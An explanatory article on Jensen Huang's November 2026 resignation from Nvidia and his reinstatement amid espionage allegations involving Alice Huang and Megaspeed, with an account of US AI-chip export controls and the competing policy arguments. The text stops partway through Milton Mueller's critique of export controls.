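# Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia and the argument over Chinese spying for American AI chips

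## What happened at Nvidia and how the United States controls AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded it and has led it for 33 years, apart from 11 days in November 2026. He resigned on 12 November, after the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman close to him was passing information to Beijing. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, after President Donald Trump pressed for it. The businesswoman, Alice Huang (no relation), had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware and rented computing power to Chinese firms.

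The scandal at Nvidia became a dispute over national policy because US law restricts which of the company's chips can go to China.

### From the first report to the resignation

The New York Times published its first report on 29 October. According to AFP's timeline of the affair, *AI and spies* (2026), the newspaper wrote that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, and that Megaspeed was suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. Two days later Trump called Jensen Huang "brilliant" and said that Washington was watching closely. The Times published a second report on Alice Huang on 6 November.

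On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors, with outside lawyers, would investigate the reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive. The directors said they had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. They said this before the inquiry had done any work, so it carries little weight as a finding. On 10 November, Nvidia said that Joon H. Kim, a former acting US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, would lead the inquiry with his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

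Accounts differ on what Huang admitted. In *A Message to Our Company*, the email he sent to Nvidia staff on 8 November, he wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologised, and promised to cooperate with the inquiry into "the national security concerns raised in news reports". He named nobody and did not say that the infidelity and the security concerns involved the same person. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) goes further than the email, describing him as having admitted an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The accounts were closer by December, when the Associated Press, reporting his answers to Congress, described Alice Huang as a woman he had dated.

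Pressure grew quickly after the email. On 9 November a spokesman for China's foreign ministry rejected the spying allegations as smears, and a US law firm announced a class action accusing Huang and Nvidia of hiding his links to a suspected spy from shareholders. That week Trump said the FBI was investigating, but still praised Huang's work. Late on 11 November, the night before Huang left, news organisations published details of a second alleged relationship, with an Nvidia employee who reported to him. This allegation raised a question of corporate conduct and had no evident connection with China.

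On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, with immediate effect. Colette Kress, chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, an investor who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. The directors began searching for a permanent successor, and Trump suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple.

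Commentators have often called this an "ouster", but Nvidia announced a resignation and gave no reason for it. There are grounds for thinking that Huang had little choice. *What Nvidia's share price could look like without Jensen Huang* (Cameron, 2026) mentions reports from the previous evening that the board was considering whether to remove him. According to CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, the organisers of a petition for his return argued that he "may have been forced out without due process". However, they presented this only as a possibility, and Jones later said only that the directors had unanimously accepted the resignation.

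### The return

The petition, "Stand with Jensen", went online the day after the resignation. It asked the board to reinstate Huang during the inquiry, or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure served the company. By 16 November it had more than 170,000 signatures, almost 9,000 of them from people listed as current Nvidia employees. Nobody outside the campaign can verify the signatures, as Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out when the count stood at 150,000. The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, who also publicly lobbied for Huang.

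*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) describes how the campaign failed at first. On 16 November Trump said that Huang had "learned a big lesson" and that he would not mind seeing him back. On 17 November Huang wrote on social media that he would be honoured to return if the board thought it right. Later that day, on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call, Jones replied that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

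The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang six days later, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday 23 November. Over the preceding weekend, Trump had posted that rehiring Huang would be best for the company and the country, and had spoken to Huang on the Sunday. Trump said his administration had also assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about Huang's return. He took credit for the reinstatement, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The directors said that after several meetings they were satisfied with Huang's candour.

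The directors also said they were confident that his return posed no national security risk, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government". Their own investigation was still running, and they said they would complete it. The clearance therefore came from the administration, which had been campaigning for this outcome. Trump added that Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. However, a person can be the target of an intelligence operation, or give something away to one, without breaking any law. Earlier in the month, Blanche had said that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy.

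Jones stayed on as chair of Nvidia. The company began looking for a chief compliance officer and set up a standing board committee to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls.

### What the market did

Nvidia's shares reached a record close on 6 October, about three weeks before the first Times report. By 13 November the company had lost about $1.8 trillion in market value, according to Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026). Other figures are lower, mostly because they cover less time. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) puts that week's loss at about $800 billion as of early trading on 12 November. The shares regained much of that morning's fall by midday, which probably explains why Baystreet.ca's *Nvidia Sheds $500 Billion In Market Value After CEO Resigns* gives only $493 billion for the week.

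Huang's troubles do not account for all of this. As Cameron notes, technology shares were falling anyway because of the midterm elections and fears that spending on AI would slow. The change in Nvidia's share price on the day he returned is a better gauge of how much investors valued him. Nvidia opened 33% higher on 23 November, at $165.57, and CNA's *Jensen Huang's stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026) puts the rise for the day at 31.5%. The opening figures imply a price of about $125 on the Friday before, little more than half of October's all-time high of $239.24. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the news also set off a market-wide rally, with the S&P 500 up 5%. Swings of that size gave the White House an economic motive to want him back, and Trump named the American economy among his reasons.

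### Congress and the open investigations

Congress had started its own inquiries before the reinstatement. On 17 November three Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had agreed to answer questions voluntarily. The two would give transcribed interviews to the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). The interviews took place behind closed doors, though press reports often call them hearings.

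Lawmakers interviewed Huang on 1 December. He denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, and told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). Two of the Republican chairs were dissatisfied with the interview, and Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness". Later that week, committee staff and members questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, and Huang returned to the Capitol to see Jim Himes, the Democrat who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, according to The Star's *Nvidia's top lawyer questioned by US Congress* (2026).

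The Justice Department is also conducting a criminal investigation into possible export control violations involving Megaspeed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, has opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised that his party will investigate the administration's part in the reinstatement.

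### What an AI chip does

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Running it means using the finished weights to produce an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time.

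A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it does arithmetic, reads from memory and exchanges data with other chips. Its arithmetic units sit idle if memory can't supply data fast enough. This matters most when running a model, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for roughly every word it produces. Large models also need thousands of chips working together, so slow links between chips can slow training. American regulators have based their limits on these speeds, and Nvidia has more than once designed a chip to fall just within them.

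### Why Washington restricts them, and how a licence works

An export control is a legal rule that bans the sale of a product to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses, or requires a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. In October 2022 it restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated concern was that China would use the computing power to design weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military planning and run mass surveillance. Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI, such as software and research papers, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones.

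A controlled chip can go to China only under a licence. The seller applies to BIS and states the product, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS then consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Disagreements go to more senior officials and, if still unresolved, to the president. The decision depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for the product and the country. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits. A licence normally carries conditions, such as a cap on quantity or a requirement to report where the goods went. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison.

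These rules also apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but BIS claims authority over them because they depend on American technology, and a foreign buyer who ships them on to China needs a licence too. Since October 2023 the seller has also needed a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. A buyer that was really Singaporean did not need a licence under the 2023 rule. Whether Megaspeed's chips required a licence therefore depends largely on who owned the company and where its hardware ended up. Sending a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the declared one is called diversion.

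### What could lawfully go to China in early November 2026

The United States has changed the limits several times. The 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links, and sold them to China legally. In October 2023 BIS restricted these chips too by dropping the test for links and relying mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The new rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more, and a further test covered smaller chips that had high performance for their area.

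Nvidia then designed the H20, which did 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its score was 296 × 8 = 2,368, well under the limit, but it kept very fast memory, so it was still good at running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 as well. By August it had changed course and agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,832, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 BIS turned the announcement into a rule, which moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth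 (how fast the chip can read its memory) below 6.5 terabytes per second.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed; approvals possible since August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8 TB/s | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

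The permission covered the H200, a strong chip but no longer Nvidia's best, since the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. To use the permission, the seller had to certify that American customers would not go short. For any given product, it could send China no more than half the computing power it sold in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went on to China, and the Chinese buyer had to show that it could keep unauthorised users off them. Chips too weak to reach any of the thresholds, including many made for video games, needed no licence for ordinary commercial buyers.

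American permission to sell a chip in China did not guarantee sales. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. The American rules of 2022 and 2023 generally did not treat renting a chip over the internet as an export, so a Chinese company could often use chips abroad that it could not have bought. The US government issued another rule on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned and a week before he came back.

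## The case that the affair exposes a Chinese campaign for American chips

Many commentators took the affair as a reason for the United States to do much more to keep its AI chips out of Chinese hands. One article was headlined "America must get serious about Chinese chip spying". Several other writers argued in detail that China was spying to get American chips and that the United States was not taking the problem seriously enough.

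Proponents of this view argue that China obtains AI chips covertly because it needs them and cannot make them itself, and that Nvidia, which makes the best ones, was easy to exploit. They conclude that the United States can no longer trust chip companies to check their own customers.

The claims about China's needs and methods rest on smuggling prosecutions, purchasing records and older history, so they would hold even if Jensen Huang had never met Alice Huang. The claim about Nvidia depends heavily on the affair. The conclusion about trusting companies draws on both kinds of evidence, though the smuggling prosecutions alone give it considerable support.

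### China's need for the chips

Michael Groen argues that smuggled chips give Chinese rivals American technology that "they cannot build" (*Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security*, RealClearDefense, 19 November 2026). If he is right, every shipment that gets through matters, because China has no equally good substitute.

Rich Lowry, who edits the conservative magazine National Review, writes in *Almost unfathomable, and still ongoing* (2026) that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has made "counter-blockade" work one of its top priorities, by which he means helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. He quotes the minister, Chen Yixin, on the ministry's mission to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to advance the AI industry. Chen's words show that the ministry treats countering American export controls as part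 of its job. But Chen doesn't mention smuggling in the quoted words, and Lowry gives no source for his claim that the ministry helps with it.

Purchasing records give more direct evidence of demand. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, drew on two Reuters investigations of Chinese universities with military links:

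- Northwestern Polytechnical University has been on the US export blacklist since 2001 over alleged missile proliferation. In October 2026 it recorded buying two H200s from a Chinese supplier. In January its cybersecurity school had contracted for access to two servers with eight H200s each.
- The Commerce Department blacklisted the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, citing its efforts to acquire American technology for Chinese missile programmes. In July 2025 the institute issued a procurement notice for a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip that the 2022 rule restricted.

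The relaxation of January 2026 can't explain the H200 purchases, because that rule excluded military users and left the restrictions on blacklisted organisations in place. The authors ask whether Washington somehow authorised these supplies or Nvidia lost track of its customers. But the records cover only 26 chips in all, and training a large model takes thousands. The records show that universities doing military research want Nvidia's chips and can find suppliers, but they don't show that China has gained much computing power this way.

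Beijing's reported resistance to imports of the H20 and H200 also complicates this case, since a government desperate for American chips would presumably have let the legal ones in. One possible explanation is that Beijing wants to protect the market for Chinese chipmakers, while companies and laboratories want the best hardware they can get. If so, the claim that China needs the chips applies more to those companies and laboratories than to the state.

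Writers in this camp also disagree about how long China will need American chips. Huang has long argued that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States and less likely to develop its own. In National Review's *Don’t Give Chips to China* (2026), a summary of the magazine's podcast, a panellist replied that the Chinese reverse-engineer every advanced technology they get and then make it themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Groen's claim that they cannot build these chips. Both can be right only if Chinese engineers can learn a good deal about a chip's design by studying it but will remain unable to manufacture it for some time.

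### Covert means

The evidence of smuggling does not depend on Alice Huang or Megaspeed. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian set Megaspeed aside and begin with a case involving Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited a customer in Southeast Asia to inspect thousands of servers. According to federal prosecutors, the machines in the warehouse were nonworking dummies and the real ones had already gone to China. When Commerce Department inspectors came later, the conspirators put out the dummies again and used a hair dryer to swap the labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

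The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, written after these charges and well before the Nvidia affair, describes another case. On 25 March 2026 the Justice Department said that two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a server holding eight chips, so there may have been more than 600. An op-ed on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop counted six men charged within three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

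Officials heard this argument before anyone reported on Huang's private life. In June, David Feith (2026), a former State Department official, told the Senate Banking Committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes pointed to "vast quantities" of advanced American AI technology getting out. The quantity is still in dispute. On 3 December, senators on the same committee pressed Huang about how many chips had been diverted and by what route. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2026) considers what Huang's testimony left unanswered.

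A black market is not necessarily a state campaign. People smuggle chips because it pays, and they would do so without any encouragement from Beijing. To show a campaign, the argument needs evidence of official direction, and Lowry looks for it in the history of Chinese technology theft. He dates the effort to 1979, when the United States and China normalised relations and the Chinese, he writes, at once began copying technology from the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for their military planes. He goes on to list the methods China has used since:

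- hacking American companies;
- getting Chinese employees in the United States to pass on information;
- learning from the American staff of Chinese subsidiaries;
- using students and universities to get inside companies;
- exploiting joint ventures, and buying or investing in American firms;
- pressing companies to share their technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

Lowry adds that the Ministry of State Security employs as many as 800,000 people by one estimate, and that a 2017 law requires all Chinese citizens and organisations to cooperate with intelligence work. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, calls the result "the greatest transfer of illicit wealth in human history".

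This history makes it more plausible that Chinese intelligence took an interest in Nvidia. It is weaker evidence about any particular person, since a legal duty to cooperate does not show that Alice Huang or anyone else cooperated. Lowry's list also mixes crimes with things that are often lawful, such as buying a company.

Theft and smuggling also give companies different incentives, which matters for policy. A company loses a great deal when someone steals a chip design, so it has good reason to guard its designs. When someone smuggles a chip, the manufacturer has already been paid and no trade secret has changed hands. Smuggling breaks export law, but the manufacturer may even gain from it. Self-interest therefore leads companies to protect their secrets much more reliably than to police their customers, which is a better argument for government action than anything in Lowry's history.

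Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, regards the affair as a serious breach of national security but doesn't think commercial espionage is peculiarly Chinese. In *Spy vs. AI*, Galloway (2026) recalls a British mill worker who memorised the design of a cotton-spinning machine and took it to America, where it helped to start the country's industrial revolution. He also quotes the historian Doron Ben-Atar, who argues that the United States became the leading industrial power by illicitly appropriating European inventions. If anything, this history supports the view that China is trying to do the same, since copying the leader has worked before. But it makes it harder to argue, as Lowry does, that such copying is the mark of a totalitarian state.

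### Nvidia as an easy target

This part of the case depends on the affair and on the business dealings of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, Elly Rostoum (2026) of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, traces Megaspeed's ownership. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese online gaming industry, and took its present name in 2023. Later that year its shares passed, through a company in the British Virgin Islands, to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. It is unclear who ultimately controls Swiftdata. Even so, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, and its Indonesian subsidiary imported some of Nvidia's most advanced hardware.

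Rostoum concludes that if officials had enforced the existing rules, Nvidia "should never have been selling advanced chips" to Megaspeed. This goes further than her evidence, because nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, which would have made a licence necessary. She acknowledges that a convoluted ownership trail does not prove state control and that no public finding has established a violation. Megaspeed denies any illicit transfers. Her evidence gives much stronger support to her narrower claim that a company with Chinese origins and an unknown owner deserved close scrutiny before Nvidia sold it billions of dollars of hardware, whether or not it had broken any law.

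The argument also draws on Nvidia's conduct during the investigation of Megaspeed. Rostoum writes that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce Department agents investigating Megaspeed and told them that a senior Commerce official had approved the contact. The department then paused the investigation and passed it to the Justice Department. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the lawyer also called the official in charge of export controls and asked about the investigation and whether Washington had played any part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Nvidia says he did not know about the affair. The timing looks bad for Nvidia, but it doesn't show that the email caused the pause, since cases also move to the Justice Department when officials think they may be criminal.

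In 2025, before the affair, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called reports of it "tall tales", according to the CyberScoop op-ed. The indictments of spring 2026 undercut those statements, but they don't show that he knew otherwise when he made them.

The personal side of the argument is less certain. A close relationship with Huang would have given an intelligence service a rare way into Nvidia, and Lowry relies on a New York Times report that Alice Huang was in touch with a Ministry of State Security officer from spring 2025 until this autumn. He leaves open whether she was formally a spy. The National Review panellist considers that question pedantic because, on his reading of the reports, she was passing information back either way. In *The Jensen Huang Lesson*, Filipovic (2026) simply calls her a Chinese spy. Filipovic also writes that Nvidia's chips went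 on from Megaspeed to China, which the criminal investigation is still trying to establish. Galloway's worry that the affair may have exposed Huang to blackmail requires less proof, because a secret relationship can do that whoever the other person works for.

### Why the writers want more than voluntary compliance

The government relies on sellers to make much of the export control system work. A seller has to find out who the customer is, who owns it and where the chips will go, and it loses revenue if the answers mean it must refuse the sale. Filipovic responds to Huang's assurance that AI companies have every incentive to follow the rules by saying that he had every incentive too, and the affair still happened. But his incentives were mixed, since he stood to lose his position if Nvidia broke the law, while the company profited from each sale to a doubtful customer. Nvidia is therefore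 a better example of the need for someone to check that sellers turn away business when the rules require it than of good incentives failing.

The Super Micro case supports this conclusion even without the affair, but it also poses a problem for people who want the government to take over the checking. The dummy servers were set up to deceive Commerce Department inspectors as well as the company's auditors, so more such visits by either group might not have found the missing machines. Groen and the Washington Examiner want action on the security of the chips themselves, which would at least reduce how much enforcement relies on what an inspector can see in a warehouse.

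There is also a limit to what better compliance could achieve. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" while claiming that it wants to win the AI race. Where a loophole exists, a company can obey every rule and still give China what the controls are meant to deny it. For example, if Megaspeed smuggled chips, compliance failed. But if it only rented them to Chinese customers, as American rules generally allowed at the time, the companies may have complied and the fault lay in the rules.

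### Beijing, Nvidia or the White House

These writers agree that something has gone badly wrong, but they blame different people. Lowry mostly blames Beijing. He presents Nvidia as one more victim of a decades-long campaign helped by American naivety and openness, so his remedies concern theft. Drawing on a 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, he wants companies to strengthen their defences and the government to blacklist offending Chinese universities and restrict Chinese investment and research in the United States. He proposes no new limit on chip sales, and ITIF opposes sweeping ones (Castro 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*).

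Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is much harder on Nvidia. He thinks the affair distracts from a scandal that was already public. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (2026), he accuses the company of a long and "brutal" lobbying campaign to sell China as many of its best chips as possible, and to leave smuggling and remote access (using chips in another country over the internet) available as further routes. He also writes that Jensen Huang knew Alice Huang was central to the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of chips. No investigation has found that, but a critic can think Nvidia's open lobbying for permission to sell to China harmed the United States without believing that anyone at the company helped smugglers. Since lobbying for a change in the law is legal, this is mainly a complaint about how much influence the company had.

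The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Why Are Tech Lords Rallying Around a Man Who Sold Out America?*, extends the blame to the billionaires who wanted Huang back. Besides Elon Musk, he names Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Bill Ackman. Krugman describes Huang as a near-potentate who controlled the supply of the best chips and the financing customers needed to buy them. On this view, Huang's supporters had their own reasons to stay on good terms with him.

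The critics of the White House have a different complaint, which is that the government had warnings and did little about them. Rostoum faults Nvidia and the Commerce Department as well, but she gives the fullest account of what officials knew:

- Other agencies proposed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security. Commerce never did.
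- Officials reportedly briefed Trump on Alice Huang late in 2025.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a memorandum about Megaspeed in May 2026.
- A classified memorandum on Alice Huang also circulated among senior officials before Trump visited Beijing that month. Jensen Huang joined the president's delegation anyway, and in September he attended the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping.

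Newsday's *Close the U.S.-Nvidia border* (2026), an editorial of 18 November, mainly criticises Trump. The editorial board objects that he played down the affair, admitted that he had not wanted to spoil relations with Beijing, and signalled that he would welcome Huang's return. It also describes a public quarrel in his cabinet, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his and other departments had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed and that Lutnick refused. The board notes that Trump issued the new rule on remote access only after this quarrel became public. It wants Congress to examine whether he ignored the problem for fear of bursting an AI bubble or to protect his own investments, but it offers no evidence for either motive.

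The failure to list Megaspeed is the strongest point against the administration. The government can list a company because it poses a risk, without proving a crime, so it did not have to determine first whether Alice Huang was a spy. Rostoum repeats a report that Bessent confronted Lutnick about why Megaspeed was not on the list, but Commerce denies that the exchange took place.

James Zirin (2026), in *The Nvidia China Chip Mess* (Washington Monthly), also calls the administration's response inept. He asks why one chip company is so big that its chief executive's indiscretions can sink markets and anger superpowers, a question the others mostly pass over. Nvidia's size is part of what made Huang worth targeting, if anyone did target him.

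### What they asked for

Writers who disagree about blame also disagree about what to do. Some want to stop chips leaving the United States, while others want better enforcement or an inquiry into the president. Two more pieces favor restricting sales. In June, Josh Hodges's *America's chip advantage is essential to protecting the American Dream* (2026) backed two bills to keep China from buying advanced American chips and the tools for making them. After the affair, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, warned in *Cutting Off China's Access to High-End Chips* (2026) that the United States risks losing its advantage. Croucher, by contrast, accepted that much about the affair was still unknown but thought it showed that America should develop AI faster.

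| Who | Measure | Before or after the first reports of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Chip Security Act | Before |
| CyberScoop op-ed | Fewer legal loopholes; serious enforcement | Before |
| Hodges | AI Overwatch Act; Match Act | Before |
| Croucher | Faster American AI development | After |
| Rostoum | Enforcement of existing rules; scrutiny of buyers' ownership | After |
| National Review panellist | No advanced chips for China | After |
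| Newsday | Congressional inquiry into Trump's handling; no presidential role in choosing Nvidia's chief executive | After |
| Groen | Action by Congress on chip security | After |
| Scissors and Wong | Action by Congress on loopholes | After |
| Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian | Further investigation of Nvidia | After |
| Lowry | Stronger corporate defences; blacklisting of Chinese universities; limits on Chinese investment and research | After |
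| Banks | An end to China's access to high-end chips | After |

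## The case against new restrictions

Not everyone who took the affair seriously wanted new restrictions on chips. Some critics accepted that China was after American technology but expected broad restrictions to hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. Others rejected export controls altogether, or thought that security officials and AI companies were exploiting the scandal. Newsweek published an argument that chips will always leak and that America should build AI faster. All of them were responding to people who want a tougher line on China, whom the press calls hawks.

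### Doing China's work for it

Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published his argument on 12 November, the day Huang resigned. He agrees with the hawks that the United States has a legitimate interest in keeping advanced AI chips from the Chinese military, and that the suspicions about Megaspeed are serious. The company reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. When Commerce Department officials inspected a site in Malaysia in 2024, they reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, which raised fears that it was bound for China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has commissioned an American law firm to review its chip inventory.

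He objects to the remedy. Castro describes how Beijing has pushed for Chinese chipmakers to replace Nvidia. In November 2025 the authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and they later resisted the H200 too. But Chinese AI companies still look for Nvidia's best processors in data centres abroad, so Beijing has evidently had trouble ending their reliance on American chips. A sweeping American ban would end it for Beijing, at Nvidia's expense.

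He also worries that a broad law on remote access could burden ordinary cloud services, and that a congressional veto could make sales unpredictable even when they meet every existing requirement. He prefers enforcement targeted at those who break the rules.

Castro counted the loss of Nvidia's chief executive and of hundreds of billions of dollars in market value as damage already done, but Huang's return soon reversed the first loss and part of the second. Both losses also came from the scandal, not from any restriction. Castro's remaining argument is his forecast about future sales, which his own evidence complicates. If Beijing is keeping the H200 out of China, an American ban on the chip would cost Nvidia little. Losses from new restrictions would fall mainly on business that Beijing tolerates, such as the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

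Hawks reply that Beijing has already decided to rely less on the rest of the world. In *US-China*, a note for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Derek Scissors (2026) argues that Xi Jinping has made this intention clear and that Huang and others ignore how far he has succeeded. If he is right, selling chips to China will not keep it dependent. But a ban would still make it easier for Beijing to develop its own chips, because Chinese companies would have nowhere else to buy.

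Targeted enforcement also has a gap, because prosecutors can pursue only people who break a rule, and renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally legal until November. Castro accepts that remote access is a legitimate concern, so on this issue he and the hawks seem to disagree mostly about how broad the law should be.

Washington has since tried a targeted measure. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List on 23 November, after stalling for months. The listing restricts dealings with only those seven organisations, but their owners can start again under another name. Megaspeed had already changed its name and owner in 2023.

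Andrew Stuttaford, who edits National Review's Capital Matters section, feared that China would gain from the scandal but still supported some new restrictions. In *China Wins Twice?*, Stuttaford (2026) worried that Beijing would benefit twice, from whatever it had gained through Huang's relationship with Alice Huang and from the scandal's damage to Nvidia. Four days later the government issued its rule on remote access, which requires a licence when a seller knows that chips will give a Chinese company significant computing power in any country. In *Nvidia*, Stuttaford (2026) called the rule good and overdue news.

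Stuttaford expected the rule to have major consequences for Nvidia, so he evidently thought the restriction was worth some harm to the company. He also asked whether Beijing would retaliate, perhaps by using its dominance of the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. He therefore accepted the hawks' claim that the rules left a large gap, and differed from them mainly by focusing on the harm that closing it might cause.

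Other writers thought China had lost. Engelsberg Ideas' *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (2026) predicted that the fallout would bring tighter restrictions on China, and the new rule came out the same day. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) suggested that the most important question for Chinese technology companies is whether Huang's support for China's AI ambitions returns with him. Castro and Engelsberg Ideas both expected the scandal to add pressure for tighter rules, but they disagreed about which country those rules would hurt.

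In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider the Nvidia allegations alongside local opposition to American data centres, which some people have linked to Chinese influence campaigns. They write that these episodes are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign, and that any response must rest on evidence. This contradicts the hawks who treat the affair as proof of a campaign, but it does not weaken the stronger part of their case, the smuggling prosecutions.

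### Export controls as the mistake

*Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, which Milton Mueller wrote after Huang's reinstatement, argues that the talk of spies and affairs assumes export controls are vital. Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy. He thinks this assumption leaves people to discuss only how Nvidia's trade with Asian data centres undermined the controls, and a Chinese plot is a convenient answer. He says hardly anyone asks whether the controls work, or whether they harm consumers and American technology companies. He overstates this, since Castro had raised some of these doubts before Huang's return, but most commentary did assume the controls were vital.

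Mueller accepts that Chinese companies want American chips and calls them willing customers. He rejects three beliefs that he thinks lie behind the controls:

- That AI is a weapon, and its development an arms race with one winner. He replies that AI is an information system with mostly civilian uses, and that there is no finish line. Companies will gain and lose market share as they have for decades in chips and computers. He blames the idea of a race on a "fantasy" about all-powerful superintelligence, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the effective altruism movement.
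- That the United States can stunt China's digital economy by withholding chips. He points to Big Fund III, a $47 billion Chinese state fund for the chip industry launched in May 2024, and argues that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps the Communist Party reach the self-sufficiency it wants.
- That America will stay ahead by putting walls around the products it leads in. He replies that it has led the digital economy since the 1990s because it promoted competition and open markets.

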